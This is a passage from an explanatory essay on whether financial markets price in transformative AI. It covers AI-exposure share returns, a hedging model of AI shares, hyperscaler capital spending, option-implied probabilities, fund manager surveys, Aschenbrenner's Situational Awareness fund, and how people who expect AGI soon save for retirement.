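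Shares in the fifth of companies with the most positive link went on to return 0.604 percentage points a week more than shares in the fifth with the most negative link. The difference was still 0.343 points when Borri and colleagues left out weeks with major model releases. It was larger when they measured exposure using closed-model use (0.516 points) than open-model use (0.230 points).

A return gap of 0.604 percentage points a week compounds to about 37% a year. Investors probably didn't demand that much extra return for a known risk. A more natural explanation, which Borri and colleagues allow for, is that investors kept revising their expectations about which companies AI would help or hurt. The sample covers only January 2024 to April 2026, and OpenRouter's customers are probably more technically skilled than most AI users.

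The two ways of measuring exposure can give different results. Borri and colleagues averaged their company scores into scores for occupations, and existing measures of what AI can do in each occupation explained less than 2% of the differences in scores between occupations. Jobs with a lot of analytical work had lower scores, while jobs that rely on communication and persuasion had higher ones. The meaning of a comparison between "AI-exposed" companies and others therefore depends on whether "exposed" means that AI could do the employees' work or that the shares rise when AI use grows.

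### AI shares as insurance

An investor who fears losing their job to AI might buy AI shares despite a low expected return, because the shares would do well just when the investor needed money. Chen (2026) models this motive in *Hedging the Singularity*, assuming a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. In the main example, a leap raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary investors' share of it, so their consumption falls by 25%. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%.

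With a risk aversion coefficient of 4, an extra dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to investors after the leap as before it. They value AI shares highly because the shares pay their largest dividends when an extra dollar is worth the most. The table shows the resulting prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a leap | Chance that a leap means extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
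|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk narrows the gap because nobody collects on the insurance if the leap kills everyone.

If a leap with a 1% chance each year changed dividends in the same way but did not affect investors' own consumption, AI shares would cost 11.8 times dividends instead of 26.5. Expected dividends are the same in both cases, so fear of being left behind more than doubles the price without anyone expecting higher profits. This fear would also distort the reverse valuation of Nvidia. If investors accepted a return of 4% a year because they saw the shares as insurance, a value of $5 trillion would require a profit of about $243 billion after five years, instead of $322 billion.

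The premium persists in the model because investors can't buy the assets that would fully protect them. Founders and early backers hold much of the most valuable AI equity, and some of the companies that will displace workers don't exist yet. If investors could trade all of these assets, the premium would largely disappear.

AI agents wrote nearly all of Chen's paper, apart from the preface, working from Chen's outline and tests. Chen says one of its propositions is wrong as written, but that proposition is about whether people would want to block AI development, and the prices in the table do follow from the model's equations. A bigger weakness is that the model's price levels are unrealistic, because its assumptions imply a safe real interest rate of 12.8% if there is no chance of a leap. So only the ratios of AI share prices to other share prices are worth considering.

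A 1% yearly chance of a leap lowers that safe rate to 10.4%, because bonds still pay out if a leap leaves investors poorer. The model can therefore explain high AI share prices and falling bond yields together, as Andrews and Farboodi note. Maresca's 2026 model also has low safe rates, but in that model shareholders gain from AI and don't need insurance against it.

Whether AI shares carry an insurance premium therefore depends on who sets their price. Wealthy people own most shares, and many already have large holdings in technology companies, so they may have little reason to fear an AI boom. The returns that Borri and colleagues measured don't favour Chen's explanation either. Investors accept low average returns on insurance, but the shares that moved most closely with AI use earned high ones. This is weak evidence, because two years of unexpectedly good news could have produced high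 returns even if investors expected low ones.

### What companies' investment implies

Companies also reveal their expectations when they decide how much to build. Wachter and Wachter start from the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. They use estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure is about 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s.

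They ask how much more productive AI must have become for this spending to pay off. AI equipment wears out at about 25% a year, so if the $155 billion of 2022 only replaced old equipment, the five companies had a stock of about 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. In the model, a company wants its stock of equipment to grow in proportion to productivity. Suppose productivity rises by a factor x. Over four years, the companies have to expand the stock to x times its old size and replace what wears out, so

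total investment / 620 = 1.75x − 0.75

They invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, which gives an x of about 2.7. This increase alone adds about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030, or roughly one point a year, which would be a remarkable boom but far from transformative AI.

The more dramatic results need an extra assumption. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another equally large jump in productivity in 2029, and the same chance again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and didn't infer it from investment. Two more jumps, which have a 25% chance, would add 58 points to GDP by 2030 according to the abstract, or about 40 according to the introduction. AI would then make up as much as 39% of the economy. Investment data support the 5-point gain much better than the 58-point one.

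Even the first jump might not be real. Managers may be too optimistic, as they were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. They may also be competing for the same customers, and if each expects to win too many of them, together they will build more than the market needs. Wachter and Wachter discuss both possibilities, and add that cautious managers, or companies trying to protect a monopoly, might instead invest too little.

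Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate expectations for the years after 2030. In May 2026, the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. If shareholders want a real return of about 8% (a 2.7% real bond yield plus an equity premium of 5 points), this yield implies that dividends will grow by about 7% a year after inflation. They treat this as the growth rate of the AI sector, which implies about a 4% chance of another jump each year.

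This estimate depends heavily on the assumed equity premium. With a premium of 3 points, the same share prices imply growth of only 4.6%, rather than 7%. Part of the 7% may also not be economic growth, because companies buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total dividends.

In the model, the expected growth raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about 3 points. The safe rate rises so little because the outcomes are so uncertain that people save more as a precaution. If that is right, heavy AI investment is consistent with ordinary bond yields.

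### Probabilities from option prices

A share price gives one number for all possible futures, while options can show how investors spread their bets across them. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. With a $400 strike, the option pays $50 if the share is worth $450 on that date, and nothing if the share is worth less than $400.

Suppose a share costs $200 today and two-year call options on it have these prices:

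| Strike | Price of the option |
|---|---|
| $300 | $18.90 |
| $310 | $17.40 |
| $400 | $8.30 |
| $410 | $7.70 |

Someone who buys the $400 option and sells the $410 option pays 60 cents and receives $10 if the share ends above $410, nothing if it ends below $400, and an amount in between otherwise. Ignoring interest, paying 60 cents for a chance at $10 implies about a 6% chance that the share at least doubles. The same trade at $300 and $310 costs $1.50, which implies a 15% chance that the share ends above about $305. The implied chance that it ends between roughly $305 and $405 is therefore 9%. Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that, with enough strikes, this method gives the whole distribution.

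These aren't quite the probabilities that investors believe in, because people pay extra for money that arrives in bad times. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of a crash and would value a dollar twice as much after it. The implied probability is

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 33%

Option prices therefore overstate the probability of outcomes that investors fear and understate the probability of those in which they are rich. If a dollar would be worth half as much to investors in a boom, a 10% chance of one would look like about 5%. For AI, the direction of the error is unclear. In Chen's model, a leap that enriches AI companies leaves ordinary investors poorer, so option prices would make a 1% chance of it look like 3%. If shareholders gained from the leap, the implied probability would be too low. Option prices would not reflect the risk of extinction at all, because no option pays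 out after it.

Exchange-traded options also expire too soon to show what investors expect of AI in the long run. Options on single companies usually expire within about three years and options on the S&P 500 within about five, because few people want longer ones and the dealers who sell them would have to manage the risk for longer. In late 2026, options could therefore give a rough probability that Nvidia's share price will double by the end of 2028, but not that AI will transform the economy in the 2040s. The two outcomes are loosely related, since Nvidia's share price in 2028 will depend on what investors then expect of later years. But the share price could double without any change in economic growth, or Nvidia could lose its customers to a rival during an AI boom.

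Options on interest rates would fit the theory better. Banks trade contracts that pay if long-term rates are above a chosen level ten or more years from now. If investors saw a serious chance of explosive growth, a contract that paid only when rates exceeded 10% should be expensive. But the contract would also pay if high inflation pushed rates above 10%, so its price would overstate the chance of an AI boom unless inflation-linked contracts could be used to correct for this.

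## Checking prices against what professional investors say and hold

If bond yields or share prices reflect a forecast of AGI, some of the people who trade them should believe that forecast. Professional investors answer surveys, publish their reasoning and, in the United States, disclose some of their holdings every quarter. Most of what they say is about AI spending, AI revenue and interest rates over the next year or so, but a few trade on an explicit belief that AGI is coming.

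### What surveys ask fund managers

Bank of America polls fund managers worldwide every month. The table combines results for November 2026 from *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) with the tail risks that Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) lists.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will a large AI cloud company announce a cut in capital spending within six months? | 52% expect at least one to do so |
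| Should companies increase capital spending? | 16% say yes, the fewest since May 2020 |
| Where is a credit crisis most likely to start? | 38% say AI cloud companies' bonds, 30% private credit |
| What is the biggest tail risk? | 34% say an AI bubble, 13% a disorderly rise in bond yields |
| Will there be a recession? | 3% expect one |

Neither report mentions a question about AGI or about economic growth in the 2030s. Fund managers apparently weren't asked about AGI, so the survey can't show that they reject it.

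A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do a lot of damage, so the 34% of managers who chose an AI bubble don't necessarily expect one. The answers also change quickly. Only 23% had named an AI bubble in October, and 31% to 33% had named bond yields as the biggest risk in September and October. Views about the 2040s are unlikely to change that much in a month. AI also came first in a separate question about what might disrupt markets, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026), but a disruption could be anything from a crash to mass unemployment.

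The answers on capital spending are more revealing. A manager who expected AGI in 2028 would probably want companies to build data centres faster, unless they feared the technology or expected competition to wipe out the profits. Only 16% of managers want more capital spending of any kind, which suggests that few expect AGI soon and also expect shareholders to profit from it.

Survey answers can also differ from the beliefs behind prices. In a mid-2026 column for Reuters, Mike Dolan cited a Bank of America poll in which more than 60% of managers expected the 30-year Treasury yield to exceed 6% within a year. Someone who buys a new 30-year bond at a yield of 5.25% and sells it a year later at 6% loses about 10% on the price and earns back only about half of that in interest. If these managers had set the price, the yield would have moved towards 6% at once, but it peaked at 5.66% in October.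 The poll counts each respondent equally, while investors with more money have more influence on the price.

Surveys of economists cover longer periods. The Consensus Economics surveys that Chow and colleagues used collect forecasts of average growth over the next ten years, but a single number may not reveal a small chance of a boom. A 10% chance that growth averages 20% instead of 2% raises the mean forecast by 1.8 points and leaves the most likely outcome at 2%. It would be better to ask respondents for the probability that US growth exceeds 10% in some year before 2040, and what real interest rate they would expect in that case, because large asset managers disagree even about whether real rates would rise or fall.

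### How large asset managers expect AI to affect rates

PIMCO, best known for its bond funds, argues that AI may be good for bond prices even if it raises long-run growth. It tracked the real interest rate that bond prices imply for a five-year period starting in five years. This rate fell by about one percentage point in total on 43 days since January 2023 when leading labs released new models, and rose by about two on all other days. The fall is much larger than the one Christensen and Rudebusch found in the natural rate, partly because PIMCO's measure includes the term premium. PIMCO has an interest in telling clients that bonds will do well, but its article is still good evidence that a large bond investor can expect AI to succeed and want to buy bonds for that reason.

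The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo (2026) predicted in late August that long-term rates could be much lower within six months whether AI succeeds or fails. The economist argued that AI will be "massively deflationary" if technology companies earn trillions, and that if they don't, the Nasdaq will fall by half and investors will flee into Treasury bonds. But if both outcomes led to lower rates, investors could profit either way by buying long-term bonds, and their purchases would already have lowered rates. The argument also leaves out an AI boom in which inflation stays high. By early December, about halfway through the six months, the ten-year yield was higher than at the end of July. Apollo calls itself a "key financing partner" for innovative sectors, so it earns money when companies borrow, and lower Treasury yields might make its private loans more attractive to savers.

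Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *From AI productivity to disinflation*, that AI will probably push real rates up. They use the same consumption-smoothing formula as Chow and colleagues, and they expect precautionary saving, on which PIMCO's argument relies, to have only a marginal effect. They work for State Street, which sells funds that hold shares as well as bonds and so has less reason to favour one answer.

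Dolan's column describes a similar split. The bank Barclays and the Institute of International Finance, a trade group for financial firms, expect AI to raise the neutral rate. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard thinks talk of permanently higher yields is "probably wrong" unless workers' share of income recovers. Barclays earns money when companies issue bonds to pay for data centres, and TS Lombard sells research to investors, who may value a dissenting view.

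All these views concern ordinary economic growth. Thiagarajan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise overall efficiency by about 0.7% in total over a decade, and another that it could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years. PIMCO and Apollo don't discuss growth of 10% or 30% a year, or extinction. If investors believed the higher estimate, the ten-year real yield would rise by 1.5 points under the formula with γ = 1. That yield has risen by about 1.3 points since the end of 2022, so belief in a strong but ordinary AI boom could explain the whole increase, even if investors didn't expect transformative AI.

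The disagreement also makes it harder to convert yields into probabilities, because investors trade on their own theories of interest rates rather than an economist's. If PIMCO's clients began to expect faster AI progress and agreed with PIMCO, they would buy bonds and yields would fall. This could explain some of the fall in yields around model releases, although no survey has established how many bond investors think this way.

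### A hedge fund built on an AGI forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and started a hedge fund of the same name. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he told the fund's investors that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would arrive in 2028. He also expects most of today's companies to lose their value on the way to superintelligence. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treats the letter as an example of how far the views of Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged.

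ifeng's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026) gives figures for this gap. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in early 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026. Professional investors expect $120 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2027, so they expect it to grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 in little more than a year. Aschenbrenner expects more than $1 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even that would be less than 1% of world output, but revenue growing at such a pace would soon affect the whole economy.

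He also estimates that share prices reflect only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's AI progress. He infers this from prices using a model of how progress turns into revenue, and his own models disagree widely. At three times the normal pace of progress, the model he calls naive gives revenue of $6.3 trillion, but allowing for companies' slow adoption of AI reduces this to about $2 trillion.

The fund reportedly grew from more than $1.5 billion in October 2025 (Goldman 2025, *As AI bubble warnings mount*) to $45 billion by July 2026 (Son 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*). The returns in the table come from *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan 2026), except for the latest quarter's, which come from Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

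| Period | Return |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 67% |
| July to September 2025 | 33% |
| October to December 2025 | 56% |
| January to June 2026 | 439% |
| July to September 2026 | −65% |

These returns alone would have turned $1.5 billion into about $13 billion by the end of June, so most of the $45 billion was probably borrowed or newly raised from investors. Many people were evidently willing to back Aschenbrenner's forecast, or at least his record.

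In July AI shares fell and Situational Awareness's lenders demanded more collateral. Son reports that the fund had leverage of up to 400%. If that means $4 of shares for every $1 of investors' money, a 25% fall in the shares would wipe out the fund. It sold most of its listed shares at a discount to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. Huxiu's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026) reports that the sale was worth about $16 billion and that the shares rose 15% to 29% about a day later. Aschenbrenner's forecast hadn't changed, but his fund could no longer afford to hold the positions. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September, before AI shares fell again in October.

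Even at its peak, the fund was too small to affect government bond prices much. Its $45 billion equalled about 0.14% of the value of federal debt and about 0.9% of Nvidia's market value in October 2025. At the $10 billion that Son reports after the sale, the figures are 0.03% and 0.2%. Research on the Fed's bond purchases implies that selling $45 billion of Treasury bonds would raise the ten-year yield by only one or two basis points. The fund could have affected smaller companies' share prices much more, especially because other investors studied its filings for ideas.

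### What quarterly filings leave out

Large US investment managers have to file a form called a 13F after each quarter, showing which US-listed shares they own. Fortune (2026) points out that these filings omit short positions and international investments. They also omit private companies, government bonds and loans. Fortune says they omit derivatives too, but they include some options, and the fund's latest filing lists call options.

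These gaps are very large for Situational Awareness. Huxiu's *前OpenAI研究员阿申布伦纳：AI已开始加速自身研发，2028年或迎来超级智能* (2026) values the positions in the fund's end-of-September filing at $1.58 billion, a small part of the roughly $10 billion the fund had after the July sale. The fund's bets include SK Hynix and Kioxia, memory chip makers listed in South Korea and Japan, and Fluidstack, a private company that supplies computing power. Its largest private investment was Anthropic, which listed its shares only in November.

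Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, wrote that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026. That matches the fall in the value of its disclosed positions, but the fund sold most of those shares, so the fall is weak evidence of what investors earned. The filing also lists positions on a single day. Comparing the June and September filings would show which positions had disappeared, but not the prices at which the fund sold them or how much it had borrowed.

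### Telling a bet on revenue from a bet on AGI

Investors can make money from AI companies without believing in AGI, so their reasons matter less than the positions they hold. The table compares how some common positions would do in an ordinary AI boom with how they would do if AGI arrived within a few years.

| Position | Ordinary AI boom | AGI within a few years |
|---|---|---|
| Owning memory chip and power companies | Gains | Gains while supply is scarce |
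| Owning Nvidia | Gains | Could lose if AI designs rival chips |
| Betting against long-term bonds | Small gain if AI companies borrow heavily | Large gain if growth raises real rates, loss if safe rates fall |
| Betting against companies that sell office work or software for it | Gains on the weakest companies | Gains on most of them |
| Owning companies that employ many office workers | Gains if they save on wages | Gains at first, then losses if new competitors can do without staff |

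The fund's best-known trades fit both columns. Prajan quotes a New Yorker profile that describes the "Leopold trade" as buying data-centre suppliers and betting against vulnerable software companies. The fund's largest disclosed holding in early 2026 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity. Heavy corporate spending on AI could make all these trades profitable even if the economy never grows faster than 3% a year. The fund's profits before July are therefore evidence that Aschenbrenner foresaw the demand for chips and power better than most investors, but not that his AGI forecast is right.

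Some ideas in the letter make sense mainly for someone who expects AGI. Aschenbrenner thinks Nvidia will lose its advantage over competitors and that gold and property will lose value. Investors who expect an ordinary boom usually like Nvidia, and the hedge fund Bridgewater, which sees AI as part of a contest for scarce resources, recommends gold and real estate as diversification. But Situational Awareness stopped borrowing and suspended short selling after July, so unless it uses options, it can avoid Nvidia, gold and property but can't profit if they fall. Aschenbrenner wrote that the fund would accept volatility but never "existential risk, even if we are totally wrong", so even he doesn't want to stake everything on 2028.

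His preference for assets that pay back quickly is a clearer sign of a belief in AGI. Huxiu describes a strategy of owning computing power and memory that will earn money soon, instead of paying for profits that are supposed to last forever. To an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, a company with steady profits is worth 10 times its yearly profit if those profits last forever, but only 3.2 times if superintelligence ends them after four years. An investor who sells such a company at 10 times profits to buy a memory chip maker at 3 times is acting on a belief that few ordinary technology investors share. The trade could still pay off without AGI, because chip companies are often cheap when their profits are temporarily high.

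A large bet against long-term bonds would most closely match the interest-rate argument. According to *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a May 2026 review of his forecasts, the thesis includes a "big bond short" that would pay off if real interest rates rose above 10%, which hadn't happened. If the 30-year real yield rose from 3% to 10%, a 30-year zero-coupon bond would lose about 86% of its value. The fund's 13F filings wouldn't show such a bet, so we can't tell whether it ever made one. It may have had little reason to, since it earned 439% in six months from AI shares, and that return didn't depend on bond investors changing their minds about economic growth.

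## Checking prices against how people who expect AGI soon handle their money

The interest-rate argument assumes that people who expect transformative AI save less or borrow more. Aschenbrenner's fund can't test this, because it mostly invests other people's savings. A better test is how people who say they expect AGI soon handle their own money. The evidence is mainly interviews and forum posts, but some of it is about people who are very sure of their forecasts and have had years to act on them.

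### How much should a believer save?

Take someone who earns an income Y in the first of two periods and lives on savings S in the second. They value both periods equally and have logarithmic utility, which is the case γ = 1. There is a probability P that savings won't matter in the second period, because AI has killed everyone or made everyone rich. At an interest rate r, the person chooses S to maximise

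ln(Y − S) + (1 − P) × ln((1 + r)S)

The best choice makes the last dollar equally valuable in both uses, so 1/(Y − S) = (1 − P)/S, which gives

S / Y = (1 − P) / (2 − P)

With no chance of transformative AI, the person saves half of their income. A 50% chance cuts this to a third of income, and an 80% chance to a sixth. The interest rate doesn't affect these shares. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets people save less and still be comfortable, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel.

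*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a March 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes the simpler rule of multiplying normal retirement saving by the probability that transformative AI won't arrive before retirement. At 50%, the rule cuts saving from half of income to a quarter, which is too large a cut by the formula above. The post also reports initial calculations suggesting that people should probably save somewhat more than the rule implies.

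People who strongly dislike uneven spending should reduce their saving even less. At γ = 2 and an interest rate of zero, a 50% chance lowers saving only from 50% of income to 41%.

### When saving more is right

AI might instead make human work nearly worthless, so that only people who own capital prosper. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard production function to argue that this is plausible, though not certain:

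output = A × L^a × K^b

Here L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If a is 0.6 and AI systems multiply the supply of labour by 100, wages fall by 84%, unless better technology or more capital pushes them back up.

Now suppose the saver would normally earn the same wage in both periods and can save or borrow at an interest rate of zero.

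| Expectation for the second period | Saving now, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| Same wage as now | 0% |
| 50% chance that money won't matter | −33% (the person borrows) |
| 50% chance that wages vanish but savings keep their value | 39% |
| One-third chance of each of these three outcomes | 29% |

In the last row, money is as likely to stop mattering as wages are to vanish, but the person still saves a lot, because someone without wages or savings would have nothing to live on. If the government replaced half of lost wages, the 39% would fall to 16%. The result doesn't change if AI multiplies the value of savings tenfold after wages vanish, again because of logarithmic utility. But the return on capital affects how long the money lasts. In the model from *How to die optimally* (2026), people who plan ahead can live off their capital forever if its return is above a critical rate.

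People also have reason to save more if they expect to compete for AI labour, as in Maresca's 2025 model. So saving more can be consistent with expecting AGI, depending on whether someone expects to die, become rich or lose their job.

### What surveys have found

No survey seems to have asked AI researchers both when they expect AGI and how much they save. The best related evidence comes from a Boston Fed paper, *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026). It analysed employed respondents to surveys conducted in December 2024 and December 2025 with a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 American household heads. About 10% of respondents in the second survey feared losing their own job to AI, so the worried group had at most about 130 people.

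Workers worried about AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year, after controls for income, age and other characteristics. If they were preparing for a loss of wages, they should have planned to save more. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that some were already short of money or expected to be soon. Prices seemed to matter more than AI: 35% of workers who could afford less than a year earlier expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. When the researchers controlled for this, the effect of AI worries became smaller and less certain.

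The survey also doesn't support consumption smoothing, which predicts that people save less when they expect to be richer. Workers who expected AI to make them more productive were less likely than others to expect their saving rate to fall. But these are plans for a single year, not records of what people saved, and the questions were about ordinary job loss and productivity rather than AGI.

Elon Musk predicts that AI will bring such abundance that saving for retirement is pointless, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Musk considers himself more optimistic than most. After Musk made this claim in January 2026, Business Insider asked its newsletter readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving (*Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*). About 200 chose to answer, and the result was a clear "no". Most of these readers probably don't expect AGI soon, so the poll is poor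 evidence of how people who do expect it handle their money.

Forums have more people who expect AGI soon, but replies come only from those who choose to post. Annapurna (2026) asked on LessWrong, a forum where many hold that view, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two replies opposed saving less. One argued that somebody with an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. The two-period formula already accounts for that 20%, and it still cuts saving by two thirds.

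A respondent in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* had shortened their timeline by about 20 years within a few months. They were still saving for retirement, but they spent more freely on quality of life and threw more parties. The theory predicts a change in this direction, though this one sounds modest. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life*, someone who thinks AGI will either fix everything or kill everyone plans mainly for a world where it doesn't arrive.

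### People who stopped paying into a pension

Nate Soares has not paid into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for about ten years, though he still has the account he opened at Google. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and he thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

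People who don't pay into a retirement account may be saving elsewhere. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace in *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he wasn't contributing to his 401(k). But he wanted to keep his money within reach and be financially prepared for an AI-enabled war or other disaster, which is a reason to hold cash rather than spend more.

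Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, fits the theory better. He told Business Insider that he has less money every year. The same article, republished in Chinese in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026), also describes an AI safety researcher who sees about a 50% chance that AI will threaten humanity's survival within a few years. The researcher gives a third of his income to AI safety groups and plans a shelter against engineered diseases, which he expects to cost less than $10,000, including food for three years.

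Journalists look for people who do unusual things, so these interviews can't show how common such behaviour is. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *No one in my org puts money in their pension* bases its title on a conversation at a London party in 2022. An AI safety researcher said there that none of his colleagues took more than the minimum pension, because they doubted they would need it. The author warns that his memory is only "so so". Three people replied that they still paid into their pensions, and another regretted every contribution to theirs.

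*No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes a Cold War precedent from a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND when its analysts feared a Soviet lead in missiles. Ellsberg and his colleague Alain Enthoven, both in their late twenties, turned down RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. They gave up money over this belief, so it was sincere, but Ellsberg was wrong, since he lived to 92.

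### AI shares, mortgages and donations

Investors who expect AGI soon seem to prefer AI shares to bets on interest rates. In the forum debate that followed Chow and colleagues' essay, one commenter said they knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it through shares because the returns were better. A computer science student who replied to the March 2025 post planned to buy AI shares as soon as he had money to save, as protection against losing his future job to AI. Both strategies assume that property rights will survive, and both require people to keep saving.

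The same commenter said that these investors liked cheap 30-year mortgages. If someone borrows at a fixed 6% and mortgage rates then rise to 9%, the present value of the remaining payments falls by about a quarter. If rates fall instead, American borrowers can usually refinance at a lower rate, so they take much less risk than someone who shorts bonds. But a mortgage counts as consumption smoothing only if the borrower spends more as a result. Someone who borrows $300,000 and puts it all into AI shares has the same net savings as before.

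Donations move spending into the present, at least if the charity uses the money quickly. The March 2025 post recommends donating much of what people no longer save for retirement. It advises against rushing through a bucket list, because most items on it should become easier and cheaper if AI goes well.

Even donors who expect AGI soon may not need to spend very quickly. In the model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate for AI safety money never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive forecast. US law requires most private foundations to pay out about that much. The model's author says the model isn't correct, and it doesn't show how fast donors actually spend.

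### Why believers may keep saving

People may not fully trust their own forecasts. Suppose someone's reasoning leads them to an 80% chance of transformative AI before retirement, but most people they respect would say 10%. If they weigh both views equally, their estimate is 45%, and they should save 35% of their income rather than the 17% their own forecast implies.

Tax rules and employer matching also reward saving. If an employer matches a worker's $1,000 contribution, the account holds $2,000. A worker who leaves the job and withdraws the money early usually pays income tax and a 10% penalty, but may still end up with more than if they had refused the match. One reply to the London essay lists further advantages of American retirement accounts, including protection from creditors and several ways to withdraw money early. Even someone certain that AGI is five years away could sensibly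 contribute, so pension contributions are a poor measure of whether people expect AGI soon.

Few banks would lend a third of a year's income to the person in the table's second row. People with children, or with a partner who doesn't share their forecast, can't easily spend the family's savings either. Others probably keep paying into a pension out of habit, because a standing payment takes no effort and changing it would bring little benefit.

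Many believers also plan mainly for worlds in which AI arrives late or disappoints, since those are the worlds where their plans could matter. Others think money will be more useful after AGI. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* argues for spending sooner, since abundance may leave people short of time rather than money, and governments may restrict what wealth can buy. Commenters replied that money might buy far more later. With logarithmic utility, a higher return alone wouldn't justify extra saving, so their argument is stronger if AI creates things that nobody can buy today.

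### What this means for interest rates

If investors see a 50% chance of transformative AI within 30 years but cut their saving only from 50% of income to 45%, then at γ = 1 they are behaving as if the chance were 18%. In the simple bond formula, a 50% chance adds 2.3 percentage points to a 30-year yield. An 18% chance adds only 0.7 points, which is less than the uncertainty about the baseline rate. Even an economist who knew the baseline exactly would infer from the yield that investors see an 18% chance, when they actually see a 50% chance.

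How well yields reflect these people's beliefs depends on why they cut their saving so little. If they strongly dislike uneven spending, fear of extinction should still have its full effect on yields, because they also respond little to interest rates, and rates have to rise a lot before they are willing to save as much as before. If they doubt their own forecasts, a low yield correctly reflects their beliefs after allowing for that doubt. But if they keep saving out of habit, they will go on lending at low rates whatever they expect, and the yield will understate their belief.

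The people in these interviews and threads are far too few to affect Treasury yields, but their behavior suggests what might happen if their views spread. Some have cut their saving, as the theory assumes, but others save as before or put their savings into AI shares. If millions of people moved money from bonds into AI shares, bond yields and AI share prices would both rise, and total saving might not change. If they instead mainly feared for their wages and had money to spare, they would save more, and yields could fall as belief in AGI spread.
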